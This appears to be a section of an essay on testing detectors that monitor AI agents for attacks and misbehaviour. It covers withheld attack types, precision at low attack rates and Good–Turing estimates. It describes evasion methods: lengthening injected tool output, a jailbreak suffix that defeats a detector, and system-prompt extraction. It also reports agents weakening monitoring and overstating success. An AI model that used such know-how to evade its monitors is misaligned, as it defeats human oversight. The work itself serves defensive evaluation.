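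Much of the damage occurred because training never set a sensible value for the marker that the sequence detector uses for unknown tools. Every tool in the training data was known, so the marker never appeared. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced 20% of the tool names with the marker during training, AUROC on unknown tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794, false alarms stayed at 5% to 7%, and performance on known tools didn't suffer. Some failures on unfamiliar cases are therefore easy to fix, provided testing reveals them.

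This experiment changed only the surroundings of familiar attacks. Attacks of a new type may well use new tools. If the company withholds every example of an overwritten print function but leaves other edits to setup files in the training data, it won't learn how the detector handles a kind of file that is absent from that data.

Changing the source of the data had the largest effect. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs by five commercial models. Every AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so detectors can learn from AgentDojo data.

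The text-based detector had an AUROC of 0.999 when trained and tested within AgentDrift and 0.996 within AgentDojo, but only 0.520 when trained on one and tested on the other. In the AgentDrift training data, the string "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary harmless runs and in under 5% of the attacks. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the harmless runs. Each dataset therefore has its own shortcuts for telling attacks from harmless runs, and they don't work in the other. But the datasets also differ in their tools, tasks and labels, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the drop.

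One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did work on AgentDojo without training on it. It prompts a language model to compare each of the agent's steps with the user's request and flag any step that serves another purpose. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is encouraging for detectors that check actions against the user's request, but Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have developed it with that benchmark in mind.

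### Average and worst case

Even if the withheld types come from the right pool, a high average detection rate matters less if an attacker can choose the type the detector catches least often. If a detector misses 5% of types, an attacker who tries 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one that the detector misses, and can then keep using that type. An AI in training can find such a gap without planning to, because training reinforces tampering that goes unnoticed.

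*Beyond AUROC* reports results for its detector with a bank of reference prompts. The harmful prompts in the bank are plain requests, so all twelve families of jailbreak in the test were effectively withheld. On Llama-3, with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the detector caught 74% of attacks on average across the families. It caught only 0.2% in one family, which adds a suffix to the request, although its AUROC for that family was 0.918.

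When the researchers added a jailbreak suffix to 850 different harmful requests, the detector caught 0.7% of them, compared with 97% without the suffix. If they had tested only three of the twelve attack families, chosen at random, they would have had a 75% chance of leaving out the family with this suffix. An attacker could still find the suffix, because the jailbreak is public.

Fixing a detector's failure on one attack family can make it worse at catching others. The researchers replaced 200 of the 1,600 prompts in the bank with ones resembling the missed family. On Llama-3, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same repair cut the average for the others from 47% to about 10% and didn't help with the family it targeted. A developer has to repeat the whole test after each repair, because the old results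 were measured before the detector changed.

A second detector with different weaknesses may help more. A simple check for improbable text caught every attack in the suffix family on three of the four models, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but it did badly on jailbreaks written in fluent language.

Attackers can also disguise a type of attack that the detector normally catches. Several detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested relied on the length of the tools' output, because it was shorter in AgentDrift's attacks. An attacker who plants an instruction in that output can easily lengthen it. Adding 1,200 characters cut recall from 77% to 3% for the detector that used tool counts, and from 68% to zero for the one that used the sequence of tools. The researchers didn't check whether the longer injections would still have fooled the agent.

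Some detectors do better against attackers who adapt. Nayan and colleagues ran two attacks that revise their queries after each reply, even if the reply is a refusal. These attacks recovered the exact system prompt 73% to 95% of the time without a defence, depending on the attack and the model, and at most 1% of the time with the detector. However, neither attack was designed to evade this detector, for example by making its queries less alike.

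Evading a detector is harder for a deployed AI than for someone testing public jailbreaks, because the AI may get no feedback on which actions the detector flagged, and one caught attempt could get it shut down. In that case, the share of attack types the detector misses is a better guide to the risk than whether it misses any at all. An AI that has read about the detector or practised against a similar one would have a better chance of evading it.

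### Rare attacks and false alerts

A flagged attack does no good if nobody finds it among the false alarms. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. If a is the share of runs with an attack, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = a r / (a r + (1 − a) f)

In the earlier worked example, the detector caught 95% of deleted tests and 20% of overwritten print functions at a 1% false-alarm rate. If 2% of runs contained deleted tests and there were no other attacks, 66% of its alerts would be real. If the same share contained overwritten print functions instead, 29% of its alerts would be real. A new type is likely to be much rarer at first. If 10 of the company's next 10,000 runs contain an overwritten print function, the detector will catch about two of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

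Published tests rarely reflect this. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share. Their own detector that used behaviour and tool counts had a respectable AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, 1,000 runs would produce about 15 correct alerts and 188 false ones, a precision of 0.076.

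Precision also depends on which harmless runs are in the test. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. The same detector flagged 39% of these and 12% of ordinary harmless runs. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. A company whose harmless runs often resemble attacks can expect precision nearer the lower figure.

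AlignmentCheck had the same problem despite its good ranking. With Llama, its standard rule for raising an alarm flagged 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17% of the harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision rose to 0.32 on AgentDojo but was only 0.054 on AgentDrift.

A rate of 2% may be about right for one group of users and at least twenty times too high for another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used language model judges to look for misbehaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions had severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% had severe cases of an agent overstating its success. In sessions from Transluce, the organization behind the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Each of these rates covers a whole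 category of misbehaviour rather than a single new type.

Serious incidents can be far rarer. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for unauthorized access, the first scan flagged about 2.3 million transcripts for every incident found. This low precision was workable because Claude, not a person, reviewed the flagged transcripts.

Low false-alarm rates are also hard to establish and maintain. Nayan and colleagues had no false alarms among about 1,000 harmless cases per round, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, a 0.3% rate would produce three false alerts for each real one. In *Beyond AUROC*, thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated set of instructions produced rates of 12% to 27% on real users' prompts. Resetting the thresholds on real prompts fixed most of this but lowered recall. With false alarms limited to 1%,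 the jailbreak detector on Llama-3 caught only 17% of attacks on average, although its average AUROC was 0.962.

### How often new types turn up

How much a detector's weakness on new types matters depends partly on how often they appear. The company can estimate this from its own records with a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

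chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of incidents so far and n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose the company has found 200 cases of cheating, which fall into 15 types, and six of those types have appeared only once. The estimate is 6/200, or 3%.

We can see why this works by removing each of the 200 incidents from the record in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 199. The type is missing only for the six one-off incidents, so new types made up 3% of the cases.

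About 15 of the next 500 incidents should then belong to types missing from the record. If the detector catches 95% of known types and 20% of new ones, it will miss 12 of those 15 and about 24 of the other 485. Most misses in this example would come from known types, so the company might gain more against everyday cheating by improving recall on known types.

The estimate counts only incidents that someone has found, which is a serious flaw in a guide to safety. If the company finds cheating mainly with its detector, types that the detector always misses never enter the record. A low estimate could mean that new types are rare or that the detector misses them. Incidents found in other ways, such as through customer complaints or random checks of transcripts, are a better basis for the estimate.

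The estimate also depends on how finely the company divides attacks into types. If it merged the six one-off types into a category called "other", the estimate would drop to zero. With so few one-off types, chance strongly affects the estimate, and the true figure in the example could plausibly be 1% or 6%.

The method also assumes that future incidents come from the same mix as past ones. A new model, a new set of tools or a round of training against the detector would break that assumption. All four incidents that Anthropic found had the same cause and happened in tests built by the same outside partner. If they count as one type seen four times, n₁ is zero and so is the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type, but nobody should rely on that estimate. Even a reliable estimate would not measure harm, since a type that makes up one incident in a million could be the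 most harmful.

### Designing an informative test

To learn as much as possible about new types of attack, the company should withhold a whole group of attacks that work the same way, along with any mixed cases that include them, in each round of the test. In some rounds it should also withhold the tools or files that go with those attacks, and in some it should use attacks and harmless runs from a team that contributed nothing to the training data.

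Testing many attack types with a few examples each is better than testing a few types with many examples. Twenty examples of a type are enough to tell a recall of 95% from one of 20%. If the company can collect 600 examples, testing 30 types with 20 examples each could lower the upper bound on the share of types missed to about 10%, compared with only 78% for two types with 300 examples each.

To find out why the detector misses a withheld type, the company can train a second copy with that type included and test both copies on the same new examples. If the second copy catches 95% and the first 20%, the detector can recognize the attack but didn't learn how from the other types. If both catch 20%, the detector probably lacks information it needs, and more varied training data won't help much. Abbasi and colleagues recommend a similar comparison whenever a detector fails on a new benchmark,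 along with a simple text-based classifier to reveal shortcuts.

Thresholds should come from the company's own recent honest work, and nobody should adjust them after looking at the withheld attacks. Information about those attacks can reach a detector through people as well as through data. If an engineer rewrites the detector's prompt after reading about a withheld attack, that attack is no longer unseen. To guard against hindsight, Abbasi and colleagues registered their predictions before testing AlignmentCheck. One prediction was that most of its alarms would be false at a 2% attack rate. This held with Llama, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 the result on AgentDojo was too uncertain to confirm it.

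The results should include recall for each attack type, the worst and average recall across types, and precision at several plausible attack rates. The company can then give a person or an AI access to the detector's scores and a fixed number of attempts to get an attack past it. This tests the worst case more directly than a random sample of attack types does, but if every attempt fails, it may only be because the person or AI wasn't good enough at finding attacks.

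A test with withheld attack types can show that a detector doesn't catch everything, since one missed type is enough, but it can't show that the detector does. A detector that catches dozens of withheld types may still miss a few per cent of types. That may be acceptable for harms the company could detect and reverse, but the company needs other protection against irreversible harms, such as denying the AI the access it would need to cause them.

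The test also covers only one part of a monitoring system. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) split the case for such a system into six claims. Three of these are that monitors cover every internal use of the AI, that they would detect an AI operating outside its developer's control, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Withheld attack types provide evidence only about detection, and even a detector that catches every known type is no help in parts of the company where it isn't running.

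### Detection evidence in Anthropic's risk report

Developers have begun to use evidence about their detectors to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the previous rating was "very low", and Anthropic had also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which was relevant to its rating for chemical and biological weapons. A test of how well a classifier recognizes attacks wouldn't have revealed that gap.

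Anthropic bases its judgement about misalignment on eight claims. Several are about the models themselves, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are about whether safeguards, including monitoring, would prevent a catastrophe, and Anthropic words these more weakly where less is known. It considers safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, and "somewhat likely" to prevent it from misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. One limitation it lists is that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

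Anthropic's overall judgement could be right even if the detectors contribute little to it, since a model without strong hidden capabilities may be unable to cause a catastrophe. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need to rely more on the detectors, and a good record on known misbehaviour wouldn't be enough to justify doing so.

Readers can also overestimate how much of a monitoring system was tested. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) amended another risk assessment to clarify that its red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system.

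In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument about misalignment. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but couldn't run their own attacks against the monitors.

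Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews. With enough access, its staff could plant attack types that Anthropic's monitoring team doesn't know about and count how many the monitors catch.
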